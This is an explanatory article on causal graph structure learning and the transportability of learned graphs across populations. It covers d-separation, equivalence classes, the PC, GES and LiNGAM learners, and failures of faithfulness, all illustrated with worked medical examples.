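# Transportability of causal graphs: when a structure learned from one dataset holds for another with a different distribution

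## What is a causal graph, and how is one learned from data?

A causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects. Each point is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. In medicine, genetics and economics, the experiments that would determine these arrows are often too expensive or impossible, so researchers estimate the graph from observational data using an algorithm called a structure learner. The data come from a particular population, meaning a source with its own joint distribution over the variables, such as the patients of one hospital. Another hospital may treat older or sicker patients, so its distribution may differ. A learned graph is transportable if what the learner found in one population also holds in another.

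Most of the definitions behind that idea need only three variables: age, blood pressure and heart disease.

### Arrows and mechanisms

Suppose that blood pressure rises with age, that high blood pressure causes heart disease, and that age also harms the heart in other ways. A causal graph represents this with three arrows: age → blood pressure, blood pressure → heart disease, and age → heart disease. This is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every edge is an arrow, and "acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Age and blood pressure are the parents, or direct causes, of heart disease. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If we added arterial stiffness, the arrow from age to heart disease might disappear, because age's other effects on the heart could all act through stiffness.

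An arrow X → Y in a causal graph is a claim about experiments. It means that if every other variable in the graph is held fixed, X and Y will vary together when someone forces X to vary, but not when someone forces Y to vary (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*).

Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule by which it takes its value given its direct causes. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, writes the rule for a variable as a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. If the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one conditional distribution per variable. With a for age, b for blood pressure and h for heart disease:

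p(a, b, h) = p(a) · p(b | a) · p(h | a, b)

This factorisation doesn't restrict the distribution when the graph has all three arrows, because the rules of probability allow any distribution over three variables to be written this way. Only missing arrows restrict it. Without the arrow from age to heart disease, the last factor becomes p(h | b), which means that heart disease is independent of age given b, and data can contradict that.

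An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. Ni calls it perfect when it fixes a variable, or gives it a new rule that ignores its old parents, and soft when the rule changes but some dependence on the parents may remain. Suppose a drug brings everybody's blood pressure to 120. The factor p(b | a) then drops out, by the formula that Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, use for interventions:

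p(a, h | do(b = 120)) = p(a) · p(h | a, 120)

The "do" marks a value that somebody set. A doctor who instead selects patients whose pressure is already 120 gets p(a | 120) · p(h | a, 120). Those patients are probably younger than average, so they would have less heart disease than the treated population, even though both groups have the same blood pressure.

### From arrows to independences

Two variables are independent when the value of one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when they are independent within every group of people who share a value of the third. Deleting one arrow at a time from the triangle produces the basic cases.

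Removing the edge age → heart disease leaves the chain age → blood pressure → heart disease. Older people have more heart disease, but among people with the same blood pressure, age does not help predict heart disease. Removing blood pressure → heart disease instead leaves the fork blood pressure ← age → heart disease. Blood pressure and heart disease are then associated only because age affects both, and among people of the same age they are independent. In both graphs, the outer variables are dependent but become independent after conditioning on the middle variable.

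Deleting age → blood pressure leaves a collider, age → heart disease ← blood pressure. The two causes are independent in the whole population but dependent among people with the same heart disease status. Suppose half the population is old, half has high blood pressure regardless of age, and heart disease affects 10% of people with neither risk factor, 30% of people with one and 50% of people with both. Among people with heart disease, 62.5% of the old and 75% of the young have high blood pressure. The share is higher among the young because age does not account for their illness, which makes high blood pressure a more likely cause.

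The rule of d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of variables blocks a path if S contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, or if the path has a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. Two variables are d-separated by S when S blocks every path between them. Under the Markov condition, any two variables that S d-separates in the graph are conditionally independent given S in the distribution. Glymour and colleagues give an equivalent, more intuitive version, in which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

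A distribution's independence pattern is the full list of conditional independences that hold in it. Under the Markov condition, this pattern includes every independence the graph implies by d-separation, but it could include others. The faithfulness assumption rules out these others. It fails, for instance, if age harms the heart by one route and protects it by another, and the two effects cancel exactly. Under both assumptions, the independence pattern matches the graph's d-separations, so a learner can work backwards from data to graph.

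### Equivalence classes

It cannot work all the way back, because different DAGs may imply the same conditional independences. Such DAGs form an equivalence class. The class of the chain X → Z → Y has three members:

- X → Z → Y
- X ← Z → Y
- X ← Z ← Y

The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and no other independence. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use Bayes' rule to show that these graphs are equivalent. Since P(x)P(z | x) = P(z)P(x | z), the conditional distributions for one graph determine those for the others. The collider X → Z ← Y is not equivalent to them, because it implies that X and Y are marginally independent. They also prove that, in general, two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes have no edge between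 them.

An equivalence class is usually drawn as a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which has an arrow wherever all graphs in the class agree on the direction and an undirected edge wherever they disagree. The CPDAG for the chain is X – Z – Y. The triangle of age, blood pressure and heart disease implies no independences, so all six ways of ordering the three variables give equivalent graphs, and no test of independence can orient any of the edges. Outside knowledge, such as the fact that blood pressure does not change anyone's age, rules out most of these graphs.

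The ambiguity matters for predicting the effect of an intervention. In Ni's example of a linear chain, raising X by one unit adds b units to Z, and raising Z by one unit adds c units to Y. If the chain is correct, raising X by one unit therefore raises Y by bc units. In the other two members of the class, raising X does not change Y. With Gaussian noise, all three DAGs fit the same observed data equally well.

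### Constraint-based learning: PC

Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, divide structure learners into constraint-based, score-based and asymmetry-based families. The best-known constraint-based learner is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It tests for conditional independences and keeps the graphs that agree with them.

Glymour and colleagues illustrate PC on a graph of four variables. Its structure matches the collider above with one variable added: age → heart disease ← blood pressure, and heart disease → hospital admission. PC first finds the skeleton, the graph without arrowheads. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables, six in all. Age and blood pressure are independent, so PC deletes the edge between them and records that it needed no conditioning variable. It then conditions on one variable at a time. Admission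 is independent of age and of blood pressure given heart disease, so PC deletes those two edges as well. Larger conditioning sets remove no more edges. The three remaining edges join heart disease to the other variables.

PC then orients the edges. Age and blood pressure are both adjacent to heart disease but not to each other, and PC separated them without conditioning on heart disease. This happens only if heart disease is a collider, so both edges point to it. An arrow from admission to heart disease would make heart disease a collider between age and admission too. The tests rule this out because they found age and admission independent given heart disease, so the arrow must run from heart disease to admission. PC recovers the whole DAG in this example, but for the chain in the previous section it would return X – Z – Y with both edges undirected.

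With real data, each step requires a statistical test. For Gaussian variables, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use the partial correlation, the correlation between two variables that remains after accounting for the conditioning set. PC deletes an edge when the partial correlation is too small to distinguish from zero at a chosen significance level. With 500 patients, one conditioning variable and a level of 0.01, PC deletes the edge if the partial correlation is below about 0.115 in absolute value.

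PC assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. If these hold and the independences are known perfectly, PC returns exactly the CPDAG of the true graph. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) restates this theorem along with the orientation rules. The related FCI algorithm does not assume causal sufficiency. It returns a less specific graph that marks where there may be a hidden common cause.

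### Score-based learning: GES

Score-based learners rate each candidate graph on how well it fits the data and search for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a high likelihood and penalizes each parameter, so an extra arrow improves the score only if it raises the likelihood enough to outweigh the added penalty. Three variables allow 25 DAGs, and the count grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so scoring every graph soon becomes infeasible.

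Greedy equivalence search (GES) moves through equivalence classes one edge at a time. It starts with an empty graph and repeatedly adds the edge that improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes edges the same way until no removal helps. The removal phase is needed because an edge added early can become superfluous once the graph has edges connecting the variable that explains the association.

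Like PC, GES returns a CPDAG and assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) states that GES finds the true equivalence class in the limit of infinite data if the distribution is Markov and faithful to some DAG and the score meets certain conditions, as BIC does for linear-Gaussian and multinomial models. On finite samples, PC and GES may give different graphs. Some newer score-based learners replace the edge-by-edge search with gradient descent.

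### Assuming a functional form: LiNGAM

The third family of methods can distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class by making assumptions about the mechanisms. The original example is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) shows that the complete DAG can be identified from observational data if the mechanisms are linear, there are no unobserved confounders, and the noise terms have non-Gaussian distributions of non-zero variance.

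A two-variable example shows how the shape of the noise can reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose Y = X + ε, where X and ε are independent and each is uniform between −1 and 1. Regressing Y on X leaves ε as the residual, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of one half and a residual of (X − ε)/2. When Y equals 2, its largest possible value, X and ε must both be 1, so the residual is exactly 0. When Y equals 0, the residual can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. This residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its spread depends on Y, so the two are not independent. LiNGAM relies on the fact that only the regression in the causal direction leaves an independent residual. If X and ε are both Gaussian, the residuals are independent in both directions, and the data can't distinguish them.

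LiNGAM returns a single DAG with a coefficient on each arrow. It requires continuous variables, linear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise. On the last requirement, Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of 693 distributions from psychological studies, of which only 5.5% were strictly normal. But Ni points out that noise close to Gaussian can provide little information about the direction of the arrows in a finite sample.

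### How far apart are two graphs?

The most common measure of the difference between graphs learned from two datasets is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. For example, if one learner returns age → blood pressure, age → heart disease and blood pressure → heart disease, and another returns the same graph with the last arrow reversed, the SHD is 1.

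The Jaccard index of two edge sets is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in either. It ranges from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical graphs. *Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) uses the index to compare graphs learned from software data and counts a reversed arrow as a different edge. By that convention, the two triangles share two of four distinct edges, so their index is 0.5, and the single reversal looks larger on this measure than on the other.

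Both measures can also show a difference between graphs that the data cannot distinguish. The chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y have an SHD of 2 and a Jaccard index of 0, though they belong to the same equivalence class. When the data cannot identify a single DAG, researchers can compute the SHD between CPDAGs, as *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) does. The SHD between the two chains is then 0.

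Two wrong graphs can also have the same SHD of 1 but differ in how well they predict the effects of interventions. Peters and Bühlmann compare a true graph of five variables with two wrong versions, one with an extra arrow and one with a reversed arrow. Given the exact distribution, the graph with the extra arrow still predicts the effect of every intervention correctly, but the one with the reversed arrow can be wrong for eight of the twenty ordered pairs of variables.

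## What does it mean for a learned graph to hold in another dataset?

Suppose two hospitals record the same facts about their patients, such as age, blood pressure and heart disease, but hospital A's patients are older than hospital B's. Blood pressure affects the heart the same way at both, so a graph learned from A's records should match one learned from B's. *Differentiable and Transportable Structure Learning* (Berrevoets, Seedat et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce an explicit definition of transportability for learned graphs.

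Their Definition 1 starts with k datasets over the same domain, which is the set of variables and their possible values. The datasets may come from different distributions. A structure learner turns the first dataset into a graph G₁, the next into G₂, and so on. The learner is transportable if

G₁ = G₂ = … = Gₖ

Definition 1 doesn't mention the true graph and allows it to differ between populations. Suppose doctors at hospital B adjusted every patient's medication until blood pressure no longer depended on age. The arrow age → blood pressure would then be missing from B's true graph, and a learner that correctly returned different graphs for the two hospitals would fail Definition 1. Berrevoets and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both hospitals have the same true graph.

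### Four separate claims

"The graph holds at both hospitals" could mean any of the following:

- The hospitals share one true causal graph.
- A learner returns the same graph at both.
- The graph learned at A fits the independence pattern at B.
- Causal effects or predictions worked out at A are also right at B.

Definition 1 covers only the learner's output. With unlimited data, and if PC's assumptions hold at both hospitals, a shared true graph guarantees that PC returns the same CPDAG at each and that this CPDAG fits both. When an assumption fails or the data are limited, one of these claims can be true without the others. Even in the ideal case, transporting an effect between hospitals requires more than a shared graph.

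### One true graph, two answers

A learner can give different answers at two hospitals whose mechanisms are identical. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give a three-variable model that shows how. As a made-up medical example, suppose that doctors prescribe higher doses of a heart drug to older patients, that age raises the risk of heart disease, and that the drug lowers it:

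dose = age + noise₁

risk = 2 · age − dose + noise₂

Age and both noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives risk = age − noise₁ + noise₂. Age raises both dose and risk, while noise₁, the part of the dose unrelated to age, raises dose and lowers risk. The covariance of dose and risk is therefore the variance of age minus the variance of noise₁, which is zero.

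If PC tests for correlation, it deletes the edge between dose and risk. The two are correlated among patients of the same age, so PC treats age as a collider and returns dose → age ← risk. This graph reverses two of the true graph's three edges and omits the third.

Hospital B has the same mechanisms as A but a larger age variance of 2. The covariance of dose and risk becomes 1, and none of the correlations or partial correlations is zero, so PC returns a triangle of undirected edges, which is the correct CPDAG. The graph from A implies that dose and risk are independent, so it doesn't fit B's data. A third hospital, C, has the same age distribution as A but a larger variance for noise₂. The distribution at C differs from the one at A, but dose and risk are again uncorrelated, so PC returns the same wrong graph at both.

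The learned graph also depends on the choice of test. Kugler and colleagues show that if the noise is not Gaussian, dose and risk are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Given enough data, a learner that could detect any kind of dependence would keep the edge at all three hospitals.

Two samples from a single population may also give different graphs. Berrevoets and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated records from one population, split them into equal halves and ran NOTEARS, a learner that searches for the graph by gradient descent, on each half. The two graphs matched in only two of ten runs. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) takes two terms from the literature on experiments. Generalisability means going from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability means going to a different population. The NOTEARS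 runs tested generalisability, the easier of the two, and usually failed. Hulse and colleagues also found large instabilities in graphs learned from real records of software defects, though they caution that these could be specific to that kind of data.

### Agreement on a false graph

The simplest transportable learner ignores its data and always returns the empty graph. It satisfies Definition 1 for any collection of datasets, but its graph wrongly omits the effect of blood pressure on the heart at every hospital. Checking the graph against the data would reveal the error, because an empty graph implies that all the variables are independent.

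That check doesn't catch every false graph. Suppose a learner always joins every pair of variables, with the arrows in reverse alphabetical order. At both hospitals, it would return a graph in which heart disease affects blood pressure and both affect age. This graph and the true triangle both imply no independences, so they are in the same equivalence class. The hospitals share a true graph, and the learned graph fits the independence pattern at each exactly, but all its arrows are backwards.

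Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Self-Compatibility*, which compares graphs learned from different subsets of the variables in one dataset. They describe a learner that orders variables by entropy, a measure of unpredictability, then gives every pair both an arrow and a hidden common cause. Its graphs never contradict one another because no causal effect can be computed from any of them. Faller and colleagues therefore treat compatibility as a necessary condition for a good learner and, following Karl Popper, argue that passing a test is evidence only if the learner could have failed it.

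Likewise, if a learner's answer depends heavily on the data, agreement between hospitals is some evidence that it has found a real structure. Even then, as with PC at hospitals A and C, the same broken assumption could have produced the same error twice.

### Fit without a shared graph

Two populations can also have the same independence pattern but different true graphs. Suppose patients in one country pay for their own care, so income affects health, but employers pay full wages to anyone who is ill, so health doesn't affect income. In another country care is free, but people who fall ill lose their wages, so health affects income and income doesn't affect health. Income and health are dependent in both countries, so given enough data, PC returns the same undirected edge for each. That edge is consistent with both true graphs, but raising incomes would improve health only in the first country.

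Predictions may still carry over in this case. If income and health happened to have the same joint distribution in both countries, a rule for predicting one from the other would work equally well in each. A doctor could use the rule abroad to guess which patients are likely to be ill, but a finance minister could not use it to predict how a tax cut would affect health.

Conversely, graphs learned from two populations can differ even when each fits both populations. Kugler and colleagues ran a score-based learner called FLOP on simulated chains of 50 variables. The equivalence class of such a chain contains 50 DAGs. FLOP returns a CPDAG, but the comparison required a DAG, so they picked one from the class at random, which had the right edges but arbitrary directions. Running this procedure on data from two hospitals would usually give two different DAGs that imply the same independences.

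Whether that counts as a failure under Definition 1 depends on what "structure" means there. Berrevoets and colleagues write that learners based on independence tests are transportable because the same independences always lead to the same DAG. But the independences determine only an equivalence class of DAGs, so for a learner like PC the sensible comparison is between CPDAGs.

### A property of the learner

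Berrevoets and colleagues say that transportability is a property of the structure learner and not of the data. They also call a graph transportable when the learner finds it in both datasets. In either sense, transportability applies only to the datasets compared. In the drug example, PC is transportable across hospitals A and C but not across A and B, which can't be determined from A's records alone.

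Transportability has also been called a weaker goal than identifiability. A graph is identifiable if the data distribution, together with the learner's assumptions, leaves only one possible graph. For example, if two hospitals meet LiNGAM's conditions and share a true graph, LiNGAM will return that graph at both, given enough data. But a learner can return the same graph at both hospitals even when the graph isn't identifiable. It could find the equivalence class and always pick the member that comes first in some fixed list, even though the data don't determine every arrow's direction.

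Transportability does not guarantee repeatable results. Two independence tests can find different independences in the same data, and so lead to different graphs. Berrevoets and colleagues designed the learner D-Struct to return matching graphs across datasets, but they say it could still return a different graph when run again.

"Differentiable and Transportable Structure Learning" explicitly states that the output of D-Struct, NOTEARS or similar learners should not be read as a causal model. These learners don't make the extra assumptions about mechanisms that would determine the direction of the arrows. They return a Bayesian network, a DAG that describes how the joint distribution factorises but whose arrows need not run from cause to effect. Such a network can describe patients whose blood pressure happens to be 120, but it can't be trusted to predict the effect of a drug that brings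 everyone to 120. The paper's definition of transportability therefore doesn't fully match its motivating example, in which two hospitals share causal mechanisms. A learner can meet the definition without recovering any of those mechanisms.

### The older meaning: moving an effect

Transportability already had a different meaning in causal inference. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, ask when researchers can use experiments in one population to work out a causal effect in another, where they have only observational data. This problem, called effect transport, assumes that researchers already know the causal graph and that both populations share it. Researchers mark each variable whose mechanism or noise might differ between the populations, which turns the graph into a selection diagram. An effect is transportable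 if the experiments, the observational data from both populations and the diagram determine its value in the second population.

In one of Bareinboim and Pearl's examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can recalculate the average using New York's ages. Suppose instead that the recorded variable is language skill, which correlates with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, and that only the factors behind language skill differ between the cities. The Los Angeles average then applies to New York unchanged, even if the observed distribution is the same as in the age example. The researchers can't tell from the data alone which calculation to use, so they need the graph first.

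In Definition 1, by contrast, the graph is the output. A learner that satisfies the definition returns the same arrows for every population, but does not establish how strong any effect is or which mechanisms stay the same. In effect transport, too, populations that share a graph can have different mechanisms. A drug could lower blood pressure in Los Angeles and raise it in New York while both cities have the arrow drug → blood pressure. If every mechanism might differ, the Los Angeles trial does not help, and researchers must work out the effect from New York's own data if they can.

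The two meanings connect when the graph is unknown, because a learned graph could then be an input to effect transport. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that causal discovery algorithms could help supply the diagram. The graph would still not show which mechanisms differ. Felekis and colleagues (2026) describe the standard theory as treating that as known. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) presents a Bayesian method that looks for a suitable set of variables to adjust for without learning the graph. It assumes that the populations share a graph, but not that the graph is known.

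### What "same domain" requires

Bareinboim and Pearl use "domain" to mean a population, but in Definition 1 it means the variables and values that the populations have in common. Two datasets can fail to share a domain because they have different variables or because the same variables take different values.

The datasets may not record the same variables. Berrevoets and colleagues say that a learner can then use only the variables that all the datasets include, and only if no omitted variable is a common cause of two that remain. Suppose age raises blood pressure and harms the heart, but blood pressure has no effect on the heart. If hospital B doesn't record age, a learner there will probably add a false edge between blood pressure and heart disease. Whether an edge between two indirectly connected variables is an error depends on which variable is omitted, although Berrevoets and colleagues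 treat all such edges as errors. If the omitted variable lies on a causal path between the two, as arterial stiffness could between age and heart disease, an arrow between them is correct for the smaller set of variables.

The range of values can also differ between datasets. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, distinguish a variable's domain, the values it can take, from its support, the values that occur with positive probability in a given population. Two hospitals can record age on the same scale even if one treats only children. Definition 1 allows for such differences, but Berrevoets and colleagues have to assume that an independence found over one range of values holds over every other range. They call this assumption mild and mostly pragmatic because people who report an independence rarely say what range it covers.

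The assumption can fail in ordinary conditions. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. If the temperature stays below freezing all winter, the winter data show no dependence. A learner that correctly reports the independences in each season's data will then draw the edge only from the summer data, even though the mechanism is the same all year.

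## How do independence patterns decide whether a graph carries over?

PC uses a dataset only to decide which independences hold. If two hospitals have the same independence pattern, and PC's tests identify it correctly at both, PC returns the same graph at both, however much the patients differ. Whether a graph carries over therefore depends largely on whether populations with the same causal graph also have the same independences. They almost always do, by an argument with four steps:

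1. Suppose that two populations' distributions both factorise over the same DAG. By the Markov condition, every independence that the DAG implies by d-separation holds in both.
2. Almost every distribution that factorises over the DAG has no other independences. In other words, almost every one is faithful.
3. Unless one of the populations is an exception, they therefore have the same independence pattern.
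4. A learner whose output depends only on the pattern returns the same answer for both.

Berrevoets and colleagues base their idea of transportability on this argument and cite a theorem in Koller and Friedman's textbook on graphical models for the second step. The fourth step holds for PC because PC returns the CPDAG of the true graph when the distribution is faithful and the tests make no errors. According to *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* (2024), software packages implement PC's orientation rules differently but all give the same output under faithfulness. The two hospitals could therefore run different versions of PC and still get the same CPDAG.

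The argument still holds if the hospitals' mechanisms differ, for example in the strength of an effect, as long as the graph is the same.

### One chain at two hospitals

Suppose that exercise improves patients' sleep and that better sleep improves their mood, but that exercise affects mood in no other way. If X is exercise, Z is sleep and Y is mood, the graph is X → Z → Y. At hospital A, exercise has a variance of 1 and the mechanisms are

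Z = X + noise

Y = Z + noise

At hospital B, patients differ more in how much they exercise, so the variance of X is 4, and sleep has twice the effect on mood:

Z = X + noise

Y = 2Z + noise

All the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with a variance of 1. The correlations are:

| Hospital | X and Z | Z and Y | X and Y | X and Y given Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
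| B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0 |

Every correlation in the first three columns differs between the hospitals, but the partial correlation in the last column is zero at both. In a linear chain, the correlation of X and Y is the product of the other two correlations, which is 0.71 × 0.82 = 0.58 at A and 0.89 × 0.98 = 0.87 at B. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is proportional to their correlation minus that product, so it is zero for any coefficients and variances. The product is zero only if one of the arrows has no effect, so X and Y are otherwise correlated when Z is left out.

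At both hospitals, PC therefore deletes the edge between exercise and mood, records sleep as the variable that separates them, and returns the graph exercise – sleep – mood.

*Perfect Tree-like Markovian Distributions* (Becker, Geiger and Meek, 2005) proves that a Gaussian distribution that factors according to a tree, such as this chain, has exactly the tree's independences. It proves the same for yes-or-no variables if every combination of values has a positive probability. Among Gaussian variables, extra independences can occur only in a graph with more than one route between two variables.

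### What "almost every" means

In the simplest case, a graph has two yes-or-no variables, smoking and cough, with an arrow from smoking to cough. The arrow's mechanism consists of two numbers, the probability of a cough among smokers and the probability among non-smokers, so each possible mechanism is a point in a square. Smoking and cough are independent only if the two probabilities are equal, which puts the point on the square's diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it.

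In *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013, originally from 1995), Meek proved the same for any DAG over variables with finitely many values. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had already proved it for linear Gaussian models, and Meek's proof covers both cases. If a graph doesn't imply an independence, that independence holds only when the parameters solve certain polynomial equations. Some parameter values don't solve them, because some distribution on the graph lacks that independence. The solutions of a polynomial equation that isn't true everywhere have zero volume, or "measure zero". A graph has only finitely many independences, so all the exceptions together still have zero volume. Drawing a fixed graph's parameters at random from any smooth distribution therefore gives an unfaithful result with probability zero.

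For three Gaussian variables, the equations are short enough to write out. Suppose that exercise also affects mood directly:

Z = aX + noise

Y = bZ + cX + noise

Let v<sub>X</sub> be the variance of exercise, and v<sub>Z</sub> and v<sub>Y</sub> the variances of the noise in sleep and mood. This graph has all three arrows, so it implies no independences. There are six that could hold anyway, since each of the three pairs could be independent either with or without conditioning on the remaining variable. Three of the six require a coefficient to be zero, in which case there is really no arrow. The others require a coincidence:

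- X and Y are independent if ab + c = 0.
- Z and Y are independent if a(ab + c)v<sub>X</sub> + bv<sub>Z</sub> = 0.
- X and Z are independent given Y if av<sub>Y</sub> = bcv<sub>Z</sub>.

Each equation describes a surface in the space of parameters. Randomly drawn parameters satisfy none of the three equations, but round numbers chosen by hand may. If every coefficient and variance is 1, the last equation holds, and PC deletes the edge between exercise and sleep even though the true graph has an arrow between them. The heart-drug example from Kugler and colleagues satisfies the equation for Z and Y.

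Meek's original proof of the theorem wrongly assumed that all binary distributions have a property called weak transitivity, and Meek corrected it in 1998. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) point this out in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* and extend the zero-volume result to a larger family of parametric models, under some regularity conditions. They also consider distributions of any form, for which there is no standard notion of volume. They show that, among all distributions that are Markov to a given DAG, the faithful ones are dense, meaning that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and open, meaning that every distribution close enough to a faithful one is also faithful. So if hospital A's distribution is faithful, any hospital with the same graph and a similar enough distribution has the same independence pattern, although the theorem doesn't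 give a general threshold for how similar it must be.

### Exceptions that are not accidents

These theorems describe how common exceptions are among possible parameter settings, but the parameters of real populations don't come from a smooth distribution. Some mechanisms exist to produce an exception. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, opening a window causes a thermostat to turn up the heating, which offsets the cold air and leaves the room's temperature unchanged. The window affects the temperature by two routes, but a good thermostat is designed to make their effects cancel, so the window and the temperature are independent.

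Exceptions also arise when a variable has no randomness left. Age affects both eyesight and blood pressure, but at a hospital that admitted only 70-year-olds, age couldn't produce a correlation between the two.

Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, discuss causal chains A → B → C in which A and C are independent. As a made-up medical case, suppose a hospital's supply contract determines which of two brands of a drug its patients get, but not whether they get the drug. Patients recover more often if they get the drug, and the two brands are chemically identical. The contract then affects the treatment and the treatment affects recovery, but the contract and recovery are independent, whether or not one conditions on the treatment. PC tests the pair without conditioning first, finds them independent, and marks the treatment as a collider,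 so its graph has an arrow from recovery to treatment. In a region where one brand was weaker, the contract would affect recovery, and PC would return the correct undirected chain.

Two identical brands must have exactly the same recovery rate, a coincidence of zero volume in Meek's sense, but one a pharmacist would expect. Different versions of PC may also disagree here. *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* describes some rules that look for separating sets containing the middle variable and others that look for sets omitting it. The treatment example has both kinds of set. Ramsey and colleagues propose Conservative PC, a modified algorithm that checks for both kinds and marks the three variables as ambiguous when it finds both. It leaves more undecided than PC in such cases, but returns the same graph when the distribution is faithful, given enough data.

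This kind of check cannot find every exception, and Boeken and colleagues describe faithfulness as untestable for someone who knows nothing about the graph. Meek also suggested that near violations of faithfulness are the more interesting problem for real data. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* makes the same point, that faithfulness alone is not enough when there is sampling error.

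### The class carries over, not the DAG

The PC algorithm returned X – Z – Y with no arrowheads at both hospitals A and B. That undirected graph carries over, but a particular DAG chosen from its Markov equivalence class may not.

To see why, take a third hospital, C, where the arrows run the other way. Patients in a better mood sleep better, and patients who sleep better exercise more, but exercise improves neither sleep nor mood. Let mood have a variance of 3, and let the mechanisms be

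Z = ⅔Y + noise, with noise variance ⅔

X = ½Z + noise, with noise variance ½

These numbers give exercise, sleep and mood variances of 1, 2 and 3, and correlations of 0.71, 0.82 and 0.58, exactly as at hospital A. If the noise is Gaussian, the two hospitals have the same joint distribution, so no learner could distinguish the hospitals using their data alone, even with unlimited patients.

PC finds the correct equivalence class, X – Z – Y, at all three hospitals. But a treatment that improved sleep by one unit would improve mood by one unit at A, by two units at B and not at all at C. If researchers at A chose the DAG X → Z → Y from the class, perhaps because they knew how their patients' exercise programme worked, it would be right for A and B but wrong for C, and they could not tell this from the pattern the hospitals share.

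A class that carries over still rules out a direct effect between exercise and mood, and it rules out exercise and mood both affecting sleep. It can also narrow down which interventions are worth trying. If exercise improves mood at all, it does so through sleep, so a doctor at any of the three hospitals who can change patients' sleep directly doesn't need to experiment with exercise. Park and Lee develop a general method that finds the sets of variables worth intervening on in at least one graph of the class, and it allows for hidden common causes. Orienting the edges requires information beyond the independence pattern, such as outside knowledge or, sometimes, differences in mechanisms between populations.

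### When a shared graph gives two patterns

The argument can also fail in the other direction, when two hospitals share a DAG but one of them is an exception. Suppose that exercise affects mood both directly and through sleep, so the true graph at both hospitals has the arrows X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. Let exercise and all the noise terms have a variance of 1, and let sleep respond to exercise as before, with Z = X + noise. At hospital A, exercise is pleasant and improves mood directly:

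Y = Z + ½X + noise

At hospital B, the exercise is a painful course of physiotherapy, which worsens mood directly by as much as the better sleep improves it:

Y = Z − X + noise

At A, no independences hold, and PC correctly returns a triangle of undirected edges. At B, substituting the equation for sleep makes X drop out, so mood is simply the sum of the noise in sleep and the noise in mood. Exercise and mood are independent. PC deletes the edge between them without conditioning on anything, and so treats sleep as a collider. It returns

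X → Z ← Y

This graph omits the arrow from exercise to mood and reverses the arrow from sleep to mood. It correctly implies that more exercise would leave the average mood at B unchanged. But it wrongly implies that improving patients' mood would help them sleep, and that better sleep would not affect their mood, when a one-unit improvement in sleep would raise mood by one unit.

The data from B can't expose the error. Suppose that exercise and mood really were independent causes of sleep, with mood having a variance of 2 and

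Z = X + ½Y + noise, with noise variance ½

The joint distribution would be the same as the one at B. PC's wrong graph fits it perfectly and is faithful to it. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives a general version of this result. A wrong PC output is consistent with the test results exactly when some distribution has the independences PC found and is Markov and faithful to the output.

A longer indirect route can leave a contradiction. In another example from the same paper, the true graph has the chain X → Z → W → Y and a direct arrow X → Y, and the equation for Y is

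Y = 2X − 2W + noise

The other coefficients are 1, so the two effects of X on Y cancel. PC finds that X and Y are independent, that X and W are independent given Z, and that Z and Y are independent given X and W. It deletes the edges between these three pairs, which leaves the undirected chain X – Z – W – Y. But this chain implies that X and Y are dependent, which contradicts the first result. Checking the output graph against each test that PC performed reveals the conflict, but not which assumption failed.

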